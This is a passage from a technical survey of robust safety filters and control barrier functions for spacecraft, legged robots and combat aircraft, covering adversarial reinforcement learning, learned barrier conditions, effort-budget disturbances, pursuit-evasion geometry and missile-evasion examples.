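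Their later work explains why a short preview often captures most of the benefit. Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, compare the starting states that some p-step preview makes safe with those that unlimited preview makes safe. For linear systems that meet some technical conditions, the gap between these sets shrinks exponentially as p grows. In the one-variable system it is

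2w̄/((λ − 1)λ^p)

With λ = 1.2, each further step of preview removes a sixth of the remaining gap. In a two-variable example, nine steps gave the full set. Longer previews require more computation because every previewed disturbance becomes an additional state variable.

The upper limit on the benefit of preview comes from assuming that the controller can choose the disturbance as well as the command. If the controller could not keep the system safe from a given state even then, preview would not help. This test takes less computation than finding the safe set for a long preview, and the designer can use it to see how much more a longer preview could help.

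All these results assume that the preview is correct. An opponent can change plans after the filter has made its forecast, so a prediction of the opponent's intentions does not count as preview. The designer can use a physical delay instead, such as the time a rival aircraft needs to roll before it can turn.

### Physical limits and the filter's own conservatism

The limits so far apply to every algorithm with the same controls, information and disturbance bound, but a particular filter may lose far more of the safe set. On the pendulum at F̄ = 2, the disturbance removes 7% of the states that the motor could otherwise keep safe. The hand-made robust CBF described earlier covers only about a quarter of what remains. This is less than the maximal safe set at F̄ = 15, so the CBF's design shrinks the safe set more than raising the disturbance bound from 2 to 15 would. A learned function on the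 same pendulum recovers nearly the whole maximal safe set.

A filter can run out of permitted commands before the system reaches a physical limit. In Fikri's hardest test, the fixed-bound filter had no permitted torque, yet the version with a disturbance observer kept the robot safe with the same motor. The fixed-bound filter failed because it allowed for disturbances that the other filter could rule out.

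If the pilot needs states outside the maximal robust safe set, the designer has to add control authority, obtain information earlier, justify a smaller disturbance bound, or accept a guarantee that holds only for a limited time. If the states lie inside that set and the filter still forbids them, the designer can improve h, α or the description of the disturbance.

For an aircraft, whether a filter can tolerate the disturbance depends on the hazard. Suppose it pulls out of a dive with about 4 g left after overcoming gravity, and gusts can take away 0.4 g. The ratio of disturbance to available acceleration is 0.1, so the recovery needs roughly 11% more height, and any much larger increase comes from the filter. For a rival that can accelerate as hard as the pilot's own aircraft, the ratio is 1. If the rival keeps accelerating as hard as it can straight toward the pilot, the pilot cannot reduce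 the closing speed, and no initial separation guarantees safety indefinitely.

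## Simulation experiments with switching filters and learned adversaries

Simulations can show how a particular filter behaves around a particular controller, which theoretical limits do not predict. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has compared switching and optimising filters on simulated spacecraft. University groups have since trained neural networks to act as the opponent in the safety game, which lets them build and test filters for systems too complex to solve on a grid.

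### Four filters on a docking spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tests four filters on the same docking approach. A 12 kg spacecraft starts 9.85 km from its target and can thrust with up to 1 N along each axis. It may not exceed 10 m/s along any axis, and close to the target a stricter speed limit applies, falling to 0.2 m/s at the target. The primary controller ignores both limits and steers aggressively for the target.

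Two of the filters switch and two optimise. Each pair has an explicit version, with a precomputed safe set, and an implicit one, with a simulated backup manoeuvre. In the implicit filters, the backup controller steers onto an ellipse around the target, where the spacecraft can stay indefinitely without using fuel. All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits:

| Filter | Behaviour near a limit | Relative computing time |
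|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Follows the edge of the safe set | 1 |
| Explicit optimising | Intervenes earlier and never touches the edge | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Chatters between nominal and backup commands | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimising | Looks the same as explicit optimising | 13.33 |

Of the two switching filters, only the implicit one chattered, probably because their backup commands differ. The explicit filter's backup holds the spacecraft exactly at the limit, while the implicit filter's backup steers it away towards the ellipse, and the primary controller then pushes it back.

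Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever a designer can define the safe set. They recommend switching filters for slow processors and for simulations that run faster than real time, and optimisation-based filters for physical tests and operations. Their simulations contained no disturbance, so they do not show which type handles disturbances best. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that AFRL's space autonomy team later built a Python framework for such filters because hand-written ones were difficult to develop and reuse.

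### Whether a controller comes to depend on its filter

A controller trained with a safety filter may never experience the consequences of its own unsafe commands. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. They trained ten agents with different random seeds for each setup, then tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

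The table shows two-dimensional docking with an explicit switching filter and the learning algorithm PPO. The last two columns count time steps per run.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Interventions, filter on | Violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
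| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Agents trained with the filter but without a penalty for its interventions relied on it for safety. When the filter was off, they docked almost as often but broke the speed limits in about two thirds of all time steps. Training with a small penalty for each intervention almost eliminated these violations.

With an implicit switching filter, the agents' dependence on the filter also showed in their success rates. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter on and 34% with it off. Training with the penalty only narrowed the gap, to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty succeeded about equally often with the filter on (89%) and off (92%). The random seed also affected which agents became dependent.

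In another variant, the agent learned from the filter's corrected command as if it had chosen that command itself. With PPO and the explicit switching filter, these agents never docked. In the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 on average with it off.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit switching filters are best for training. Such a filter does not intervene until the last moment, so the agent sees more varied situations. With optimising filters, agents docked successfully earlier in training but needed more data to reach high rewards. The recommendation for operational use is the reverse, and a designer could reasonably train with one type and fly with another if the controller does not depend on either.

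Training behind a filter can also improve performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that choose each command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the filter and its penalty from training shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 across three systems. Because the experiment removed both together, it does not show how much of the benefit came from the penalty.

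A designer can keep a controller from depending on the filter by adding the filter only after training. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, using neural controllers that steer one spacecraft around another to inspect it. Their CBF filter limits the closing speed to what the thrusters can still cancel before a collision, much like the margin in the wall example. When laboratory quadrotors reproduced the spacecraft's motion at a smaller scale, the controllers and filter coped with real-world disturbances, but the tests did not include an adversary.

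### Training a controller against an adversary

Adversarial reinforcement learning approximates the solution of the safety game with three neural networks:

- The **critic** estimates Q(x, u, w), the smallest margin the vehicle will ever reach if the controller applies u and the disturbance is w now, and both play well afterwards.
- The **controller** chooses a command u for each state x.
- The **disturbance policy** chooses a disturbance w after seeing both the state and the command.

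Training repeats three steps. First, a simulator plays the controller against the disturbance policy and stores what happens. Next, the critic moves each estimate towards a target based on the following state:

(1 − γ)ℓ′ + γ min{ ℓ′, Q(x′, u′, w′) }

The primes mark values one time step later, ℓ is the current margin, and γ is a constant just below 1. For example, if the next margin is 0.30 m, the critic predicts a later minimum of 0.10 m, and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.12 m. Taking the smaller of the two margins follows the Isaacs equation. The discount γ helps the estimates converge but makes this target slightly optimistic, an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1. Finally, the controller changes its commands to raise the critic's estimate, and the disturbance policy changes its disturbances to lower it.

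Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac developed this scheme for safety in 2023 under the name ISAACS. Two networks that train against each other may keep reacting to each other without settling. MAGICS, a later method by Wang, Hu, Nguyen and Fisac, lets the disturbance policy learn faster than the controller, so it stays close to the best attack on the current controller. They proved that this training converges to a local equilibrium, where a small change to either policy alone would not improve it.

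### A barrier condition without an explicit model

The discrete barrier condition from the safety game, min_w V(F(x, u, w)) ≥ β(V(x)), requires a model F that predicts the next state. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues replaced it with a condition on the critic, which they call a robust Q-CBF:

min_w Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x))

In exact form, Q(x, u, w) is the smaller of the current margin ℓ(x) and the value V of the next state. The two conditions are equivalent throughout the safe set because ℓ(x) ≥ V(x) ≥ β(V(x)) there, so the current margin always meets the requirement and only the next state can violate it. A permitted command therefore still always exists.

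On the small grid used earlier, a vehicle 10 cells from the wall at speed 3 has V = 7. These are the values of Q:

| Braking | No push | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |

With β(r) = r/2, the worst entry in a row must be at least 3.5. If the pilot wants to hold speed, the filter brakes by 1, the smallest change that qualifies. It decides this from the table alone, without calculating where the vehicle will be. For a walking robot, the critic replaces the table. The equations of motion may therefore be unknown or too complicated to write down, and the disturbance can enter them in any way. However, the critic learns from a simulator or a physical system, so if the simulator is wrong, Q will be wrong too.

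During operation, the filter cannot search every possible disturbance for every command, so it evaluates Q only at the disturbance that the disturbance policy outputs. The original disturbance policy was trained to attack the trained controller, but the filter has to assess commands from any pilot. Oh and colleagues therefore train another disturbance policy against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs.

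They first tested the learned filter on the pendulum whose maximal robust safe set they had computed. They compared it with filters built on two hand-made barriers, started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's safe set, and calculated the worst disturbance for each filter numerically. None of the three filters failed, so the learned filter's advantage on the pendulum was its much larger safe set.

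The harder test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The disturbance was a force of up to 50 N, roughly a third of the robot's weight, applied at any point on its torso and in any direction. A run failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground.

| Controller | Safe runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No filter | 16% |
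| Switching filter | 38% |
| Robust Q-CBF | 100% |

The switching filter intervenes only when the estimated value V reaches zero, so it has no margin for estimation error. If the estimate is 2 cm too high, the true value is already −2 cm when the filter acts. The Q-CBF filter starts correcting earlier. The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot often made little progress, while the Q-CBF filter made much smaller changes to the commands and kept the robot walking.

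### What a learned adversary can miss

The attacker in the quadruped test was the same disturbance policy that the Q-CBF filter uses for its predictions. The 100% result therefore shows that the filter withstands that policy, but a different attacker might succeed. The pendulum test was more demanding in this respect because the numerical calculation produced a separate worst case for each filter. That calculation is practical only for systems with few variables.

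Oh and colleagues prove only local robustness for the learned filter. If the disturbance policy is the worst among all policies with similar network parameters, a command acceptable against it is also acceptable against the others, but a very different policy may do more harm.

On the small grid, V is 6 at 9 cells from the wall and speed 3, so the filter should permit an action only if its worst value of Q is at least 3. If the disturbance policy wrongly predicts no push, the filter computes a value of exactly 3 for holding speed and permits it. If a push comes, the vehicle ends up 5 cells from the wall at speed 4, where an opponent can force a crash.

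Even a perfect disturbance policy would not restore the exact guarantee, because the proof assumes that V and Q solve the game exactly and a neural network only approximates them. Test runs cannot fully replace that guarantee. Fifty runs without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

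Oh and colleagues suggest strengthening the filter with verification after training, but they report no such verification for the quadruped. One method tests the learned value function on many sampled states and corrects its safety threshold to obtain a statistical guarantee. Another simulates the game ahead from the current state during operation, as the gameplay filters in a later section do. Both can catch errors in the critic, but if they use a learned opponent, they can miss the same attacks that the disturbance policy misses.

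### Limiting an opponent's total effort

A peak bound lets the adversary apply the maximum disturbance indefinitely, which makes a filter very conservative about disturbances that are strong but brief. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, September 2026) limits the disturbance's total effort instead. LEAP stands for "least-effort adversarial potential".

The designer chooses a fixed fallback controller and a function c(w), such as |w| or w², that gives the effort per unit time of a disturbance w. The potential J(x) is the smallest total effort, ∫c(w)dt, that can make the vehicle fail from state x while the fallback is in control. It is zero once the vehicle has failed, and infinite if no disturbance can cause a failure.

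In the wall example, let the fallback be full braking at 50 m/s² and let c(w) = |w|, so that effort measures how much speed the pushes add. The cheapest attack is a single kick right away, because waiting gives the brakes time to work. A kick of Δv increases the stopping distance to (v + Δv)²/100, which gives

J = 10√d − v

At a distance of 144 m and a speed of 100 m/s, J is 20 m/s, because a sudden gain of 20 m/s would raise the stopping distance to exactly 144 m.

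The simplest LEAP filter is a switching filter with an effort budget D. It passes the nominal command while J is above D and switches to the fallback when J is at or below D. If the vehicle starts with J ≥ D and the disturbance's total effort stays below D, the vehicle never fails. Suppose it did fail. Since J changes continuously, it must have equalled D at some last moment before the failure, and the fallback was in control from then on. Causing a failure from that state takes an effort of at least D, which is more than the disturbance's total effort.

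The table compares this filter with a peak-bound filter for three pushes, each with a total effort of 20 m/s. It gives the distance at which a vehicle travelling at 100 m/s must brake fully.

| Strongest push | Total duration | Peak-bound filter | Effort-budget filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 2 s | 125 m | 144 m |
| 40 m/s² | 0.5 s | 500 m | 144 m |
| 100 m/s² | 0.2 s | No distance suffices | 144 m |

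The effort budget helps most when the disturbance is short and strong. It is slightly more conservative for the weak push because it also allows for the same effort arriving in a single kick.

So and colleagues describe two further versions. Because J − D is an ordinary CBF for the undisturbed vehicle, a quadratic program can smooth the commands while J is above D, with the fallback still taking over below it. The other version keeps track of the effort A that the disturbance has already spent and requires

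min_w { J̇ + c(w) } ≥ −κ(J − D + A)

with a positive constant κ. This keeps J at or above D − A, so the filter relaxes as the opponent uses up its budget. If pushes have already spent 15 of the 20 m/s, a vehicle at 100 m/s need not brake fully until 110 m. But the filter then has to measure the disturbance, and overestimating A would make it relax too soon.

For systems without a formula for J, an adversary and the fallback are trained by reinforcement learning. The adversary learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible, and the fallback then learns to avoid states where little effort would cause a failure. One round of training was enough in the experiments.

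They first compared the filters on a vehicle that moves along a line, with disturbances whose peaks exceeded the bounds of the peak-bound filters but whose total effort stayed within D. The LEAP filter avoided collisions in the runs they show, while both peak-bound filters allowed some. This mainly illustrates the effect of a wrong bound, since the disturbances satisfied only the LEAP filter's assumption. Raising the peak bound made the other filters safer, but they intervened more than the LEAP filter for the same observed safety.

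Three other simulations used disturbances that did not come from the filter's own training adversary:

- **Steering noise.** A car had to reach a goal past an obstacle. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, LEAP reached the goal fastest as the noise increased. It let the car pass close to the obstacle when the car's heading made a collision hard to cause.
- **A hostile crowd.** A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents that normally moved at 0.9 m/s. An adversary briefly pushed agents towards the robot once they came within its sensing range. LEAP achieved a better trade-off between safety and reaching the finish line than peak-bound filters at every bound tested. Low bounds allowed too many collisions and high ones held the robot back.
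- **Delayed actuators.** Six vehicles had to swap positions while their accelerations lagged behind their commands, which had not happened in training. LEAP again had the best trade-off. The peak-bound filter was competitive at moderate delays but deteriorated sharply at longer ones.

In a physical test, a Unitree Go2 walked through four waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random moments. In training, the drone had always flown straight. The robot with the LEAP filter had the highest safety rate and got closest to the last waypoint within 30 seconds, followed by the one with the peak-bound filter.

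So and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the exact potential, not the learned estimate, whose training is not proven to converge. The guarantee also no longer holds once the total effort reaches D. An effort budget therefore suits gusts, wakes and sudden swerves better than an adversary that can keep manoeuvring throughout a fight.

### Setting the disturbance set from data

When the right bound is unknown, a designer can estimate it from recorded behaviour. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, October 2026) does this for robots that see through cameras. The robot uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. A disturbance here is an alternative prediction, such as an object sliding further than usual.

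They accept an alternative prediction if it is close enough to the normal one and also resembles states in the training data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To set the limit, they find the largest prediction error in each recording kept out of training, then choose a value that covers a given share of those recordings, such as 99%. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that a new recording will stay within the limit with at least that probability if it comes from the same conditions.

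A simulated car with a speed of 1 m/s and an unpredictable drift of up to 0.3 m/s in each direction shows how much the limit matters:

| Limit on divergence | Safe states classed as unsafe | Unsafe states classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated value | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated value | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated value | 73.3% | 0.7% |

Doubling the divergence limit made the filter class almost three quarters of the safe states as unsafe. This allowed a physical shift only about 1.4 times as large, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift for a bell-shaped prediction of fixed width. When the disturbance randomly reversed the steering, doubling the limit raised the share of safe states classed as unsafe from 3.7% to 12.6%. The effect of setting the limit too high therefore varies greatly between disturbances.

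Requiring predictions to resemble the training data was just as important. In another simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another without knowing the block's weight or friction. Without the requirement, the filter predicted physically impossible accidents and the arm never completed the task. With one task controller, the arm succeeded in 44% of runs without a filter and 73% with the calibrated filter, while failures fell from 54% to 19%. In a physical test, a robot arm served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, and the calibrated filter cut failures from 44% to 13%.

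The statistical guarantee has the same weakness against an intelligent opponent as the adaptive schemes described earlier. If the opponent flies gently while engineers collect data, the data come from different conditions than the fight, and the 99% figure no longer applies.

### Training a competitor inside its filter

Hamilton and colleagues treat dependence on a filter as a risk, because the filter may be off when the controller operates. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues instead keep the same filter on during the controller's training and operation, so the controller can learn to work with it. They first train a robust Q-CBF filter with MAGICS, then train a task controller to compete while the filter corrects its commands.

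Their theory concerns exploitability, which measures how much worse a controller does against an opponent that targets its weaknesses than against optimal play. A perfect filter passes every safe command unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Wu and colleagues prove that with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies. Any safe strategy that gave a player an advantage in the original game would pass through the filter unchanged and bring the same gain in the filtered game, which an equilibrium rules out. A perfect filter therefore doesn't hurt performance against an opponent that also plays safely. The theorem doesn't cover opponents that risk unsafe actions, and real filters are not perfect.

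The experiments tested the method in a touchdown game between two simulated Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end line, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The comparison included four ordinary training methods, each with and without the same filter added after training. In the symmetric game, the robot trained inside its filter won 76.5% of its matches, and the best alternative won 56.0%. The strongest opponent of the robot trained inside its filter won 11 percentage points more matches than it lost, while the strongest opponents of the other robots had margins of 54 to 75 points. Some of those opponents had no filter, so the result extends beyond the case that the theorem covers.

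Adding the filter only after training made the robots safer in this game but barely more competitive. The largest gain in the share of matches without a safety violation was 22.4 percentage points, while no win rate changed by more than 7.4. In a second version, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter often reduced the win rate:

| Training method | Win rate without filter | Win rate with filter added afterwards |
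|---|---|---|
| Ending the match at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Training inside the filter | – | 77.5% |

The controllers trained without a filter kept issuing commands that the filter had to change, which hurt their play. Much of the performance loss that a filter appears to cause can thus come from a mismatch between filter and controller. Training the two together can remove this mismatch without changing the disturbance bound.

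Even the robot trained inside the filter violated a safety limit in 10% of symmetric matches and about 12% of attack-and-defence matches. In physical trials against a human, it scored in seven of ten attacks and held its line in seven of ten defences, with two safety violations as attacker and one as defender. The best alternative scored in five attacks and held its line in six defences. With ten trials per role, these differences are too small to rank the two methods reliably, but the trials did test both robots against tactics they had not met in training.

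## Simulated engagements with pursuing aircraft and missiles

An aircraft in combat has to avoid opponents that steer towards it. The earlier equation of motion can include their steering if the state describes the opponent's position relative to the aircraft.

### The opponent's turn as a disturbance

Take two aircraft that fly level at the same constant speed v. Let x be the opponent's distance ahead, y its distance to the left, and ψ its heading relative to one's own. If u is the turn rate of one's own aircraft and w is the opponent's, then

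ẋ = −v + v cos ψ + uy

ẏ = v sin ψ − ux

ψ̇ = w − u

The terms uy and ux arise because the coordinates rotate with the aircraft when it turns. The opponent's turn rate w appears only in the last line because turning changes the opponent's heading immediately but its position only later. The disturbance bound w̄ is the opponent's maximum turn rate.

As in the wall example, distance alone cannot serve as a barrier function. The function must also account for how both aircraft could turn from now on, and solving the safety game produces one that does.

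### Two aircraft with equal speed and turn rate

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) presents an algorithm that finds the unsafe states of such games by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The game of two identical aircraft became a standard test for it. In the usual version, both aircraft fly at 5 distance units per time unit and turn at up to 1 radian per time unit, and the opponent wins by coming within 5 distance units. The worst opponent nearly always turns as hard as possible, because its turn rate w affects the rate of change of the value function V only through the product w ∂V/∂ψ.

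The shape of the unsafe region depends strongly on the relative heading. If both aircraft point the same way, the region is only the collision disc, because the pilot can copy every turn the opponent makes, which keeps the two velocities equal and the separation constant. If they meet head-on, copying does not help, and the region stretches far ahead of the aircraft. The region is not convex, and its surface is not smooth everywhere. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) describes it mostly in closed form.

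A simple escape manoeuvre shows how far ahead the danger can extend. The pilot picks a direction, turns to it as hard as possible and then flies straight. Turning through an angle χ (in radians) with radius ρ loses the pilot a distance of ρ(χ − sin χ) in the final direction, because the aircraft is not flying fully in that direction during the turn. The opponent's best response is to turn to the same direction, which also loses it some distance. The final separation is the initial lead in that direction, minus the distance the pilot loses by turning, plus the distance the opponent loses.

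For example, suppose both aircraft fly at 250 m/s, turn at up to 0.2 radians per second (a lateral acceleration of about 5 g), and must stay 150 m apart. Their minimum turning radius is 1,250 m. If they meet head-on at a distance of 2,917 m, the best escape is a turn of 121 degrees. The escaping aircraft starts with a lead of 1,504 m in the escape direction. Its turn reduces that lead by 1,569 m, while the opponent has to turn only 59 degrees, which adds 215 m. The final separation is therefore 1,504 − 1,569 + 215 = 150 m. This kind of escape fails if the aircraft start any closer.

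If the opponent instead kept flying straight, an immediate hard turn would work from about 1,230 m. Allowing for a hostile opponent makes the required distance about 2.4 times as long.

### An opponent that turns faster

The same calculation gives the distance this escape needs when the opponent keeps its speed but turns more tightly. The last column assumes the opponent can change direction instantly.

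| Opponent's position | Equal turn rate | Twice the turn rate | Instant turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, same heading | 150 m | 150 m | 150 m |
| Beside, same heading | 150 m | 280 m | 340 m |
| Ahead, same heading | 150 m | 1,660 m | 3,130 m |
| Ahead, head-on | 2,920 m | 3,050 m | 3,130 m |

Extra agility matters most for an opponent that is ahead and flying away. If its turn rate equals the pilot's, it cannot come back at the pilot without giving the pilot time to turn as well, but with twice the turn rate it can. In a head-on meeting, the opponent is already pointing at the pilot, so faster turning adds only about 5%. Overestimating the opponent's turn rate therefore does little harm in a head-on meeting but a lot when the opponent is ahead and flying away.

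These distances are sufficient for safety, but a better escape maneuver might work from closer in. Comparing the places each aircraft can reach is not enough to determine whether such a maneuver exists. *A time-optimal feedback control for a particular case of the game* (2020) shows that, for vehicles with a minimum turning radius, a pursuer that can reach every place the evader can reach does not necessarily catch the evader.

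The table also holds only for equal speeds. A faster opponent will eventually catch an aircraft that flies straight away from it, even if the opponent starts directly behind. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game* notes that formulas exist for aircraft with unequal speeds and turning radii. However, *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential* (2015) states that using them requires knowing the opponent's manoeuvring ability exactly in advance and measuring its heading continuously. A pilot facing an unfamiliar aircraft can do neither of these things.

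### A collision filter for fixed-wing aircraft

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter for three-dimensional flight that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft from crossing a geofence, defined by a set of geometric planes. Their model has three state variables for position, three for orientation and one for speed. The filter commands forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. Like a real aeroplane, the modelled aircraft has to bank before it can turn.

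Their collision margin starts from the distance to the other aircraft, less a 30 m safety radius. Because the commands do not affect this margin at once, they add a multiple of its rate of change:

h_e = h + ḣ/γ

With γ set to 0.1 per second, h_e is the margin minus the distance covered in ten seconds at the current closing speed. In the first simulation, this extended barrier made the aircraft speed up and climb over an intruder. It failed when there was a geofence ahead. The formula contains no bank angle, so the filter could not make the aircraft roll and instead slowed it to a stop in mid-air.

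To fix this, they calculated the turn rate that would be safe and subtracted a penalty for deviating from it:

h_b = h_e − (R_s − R)²/(2μ)

Here R is the actual turn rate, R_s is the safe turn rate and μ is a small constant. Since R depends on the bank angle, the filter can now use roll. In a combined test, the aircraft accelerated, pulled up and turned left to avoid the intruder, then turned right and flew along the geofence.

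The filter merges the collision margin and the two geofence margins into one function that approximates the smallest of the three. The approximation is safe because it never exceeds the true minimum, but with the paper's settings it can be up to 157 m too low. The filter may therefore treat a limit as up to 157 m closer than it is.

Another version computes a safe velocity and relies on an existing autopilot to follow it. It includes a term from input-to-state safety to account for the autopilot's tracking errors. It also passed the combined test, but needed larger control inputs.

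Finally, Molnar and colleagues tested the filter with the turn-rate penalty on a detailed model of the X-62A VISTA, with a neural network as the nominal controller. The filter kept the simulated X-62A clear of the other aircraft. None of the filters' proofs limits the commands, so they tuned the parameters until the commands stayed reasonable.

#### What the filter assumes about the intruder

The proofs assume that the other aircraft's position and velocity are known functions of time. In the simulations whose settings are listed, the intruder flew straight. It started 3,048 m to the right and closed at 122 m/s, so it would have collided after 25 seconds. With the extended barrier, the filter starts to act when the two aircraft are about 2,470 m apart, about 20 seconds before the collision would occur.

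A robust version would have to allow for the intruder's acceleration. If the intruder can accelerate towards the aircraft at up to 50 m/s², adding this worst case to the extended barrier's condition increases the distance at which the filter first intervenes to about 7,470 m. In the simulated encounter, the filter would already have been active at the start and would have commanded 44 m/s² directly away from the intruder. An aeroplane can produce that much acceleration sideways by turning, but not along its direction of flight. The filter suits traffic that follows a predictable path, but avoiding a hostile pilot would require a different barrier.

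*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) also leaves out the opponent. It uses a barrier function to keep a learned controller within limits on speed, pitch and altitude as it flies between waypoints. The aircraft never broke these limits, and its performance was competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the override ignored the nominal command and flew a safe manoeuvre. Briefly overriding the controller does little harm in waypoint flight, but an opponent could exploit it.

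### Why a peak bound suits missiles badly

An F-16 can turn at up to 9 g. The true limits of modern missiles are secret, so this example assumes a missile that can accelerate at 30 g and flies at 1,200 m/s, roughly Mach 4 at high altitude. If the filter treats 30 g as a permanent bound on acceleration in any direction, the disturbance is 3.3 times the aircraft's control authority. No distance is then safe, by the earlier argument about authority ratios, so the filter is no help once it accounts for a missile.

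A real missile is much more limited, because it flies fast and soon stops accelerating:

| | Speed | Lateral acceleration | Turning radius | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 m/s | 9 g | 0.7 km | 20°/s |
| Missile at full speed | 1,200 m/s | 30 g | 4.9 km | 14°/s |
| Missile at half speed | 600 m/s | 7.5 g | 4.9 km | 7°/s |

The last row assumes that lift limits the missile's turns. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at half speed the missile can produce only a quarter of its full-speed lateral acceleration, less than the aircraft can. Even at full speed, its turning circle is seven times as wide as the aircraft's. If it overshoots, it needs about 13 seconds to turn around and loses more speed in the turn.

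Drag also limits how far the missile can chase. Suppose its motor burns out at 1,200 m/s and it then loses half its speed every 10 km. It slows to 300 m/s after 20 km, which takes 36 seconds. An aircraft flying straight away at 300 m/s covers 10.8 km in that time, so the missile never reaches it if the aircraft's lead at burnout was more than 9.2 km. In air twice as dense, the missile would lose half its speed every 5 km, and the aircraft would need a lead of only 4.6 km. The aircraft can therefore escape from some states, although a permanent peak bound rules them all out.

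A designer can recover them by making the missile's speed part of the state and letting the bound depend on it:

w̄(v_m) = 30 g × (v_m/1200)²

The robust barrier condition still applies, because it depends only on the worst disturbance at the current state. The model must also describe how the missile loses speed, or the simulated missile could stay fast forever. An effort budget like the one in the previous section is simpler, but a fixed total does not capture how altitude and speed change what the missile can do.

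### Learning a barrier from miss distances

*BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source simulator in which a learning agent can practise against missiles beyond visual range, at distances of up to 100 km. It combines a detailed F-16 model with a missile that accelerates to Mach 4, climbs into thin air to extend its range and then steers towards the target. Such a model is too complicated for a barrier function designed by hand. In the paper's example, the F-16 turns away from the missile and dives into denser air, which slows the missile.

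The agent does not observe the missile, which is usually too small for the aircraft's radar to detect at long range. It receives the time and location of the launch, because warning sensors can detect the flash of the motor. A filter that relies on the missile's current position and speed would also lack those measurements, so it would have to allow for every missile state consistent with the launch.

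The agent receives its reward only after the missile has hit or run out of fuel and speed. The reward is the miss distance, the smallest distance between the aircraft and the missile during the flight. With two missiles from different directions, the reward is the smaller of the two miss distances, so the aircraft must evade each missile without exposing itself to the other. This reward has the same form as the score in the safety game.

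In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Create Control Barrier Functions for Explicit Risk Mitigation in Adversarial Environments* (2021), Edvards Scukins and Petter Ögren use a learned value function as a control barrier function for an aircraft facing a guided missile. They apply reinforcement learning in a detailed simulator to obtain the value function V, which estimates the worst-case future separation between the aircraft and the missile. They also analyse which learning problems yield value functions that are valid barriers.

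The pilot sets the acceptable risk as a minimum separation c, and the filter uses

h = V − c

The filter then permits only commands that keep the predicted separation at or above c. A pilot can lower c to press an attack or raise it when getting home matters more. Changing c requires no retraining because V stays the same. Since c is a distance and not a probability of being hit, the pilot still has to judge how dangerous a given separation is. The guarantee also depends on the simulated missile. If the real missile keeps its speed longer than the simulated one, V overestimates the separation everywhere.

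### Reaching a goal while a pursuer interferes

Two studies from 2026 measure whether a vehicle can complete a task while an opponent tries to catch it. In *TrajEdit* (Teshome, Honarpisheh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to cross a flat field with obstacles. A neural network plans its path, and a CBF filter takes over when the pursuer comes close. The filter knows the pursuer's top speed but not its plans. Its condition amounts to

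speed away from the pursuer ≥ v_P − γb/(2r)

where v_P is the pursuer's top speed, r is the distance between them, γ is a constant and b = r² − r_min² is the barrier for a minimum distance r_min. At the minimum distance, b is zero and the robot must retreat at v_P or faster. It can do so only if it is at least as fast as the pursuer, which was true in every test.

The pursuer headed either straight for the robot or toward its predicted position. Each row covers 500 runs with box-shaped obstacles. The few remaining runs reached the time limit.

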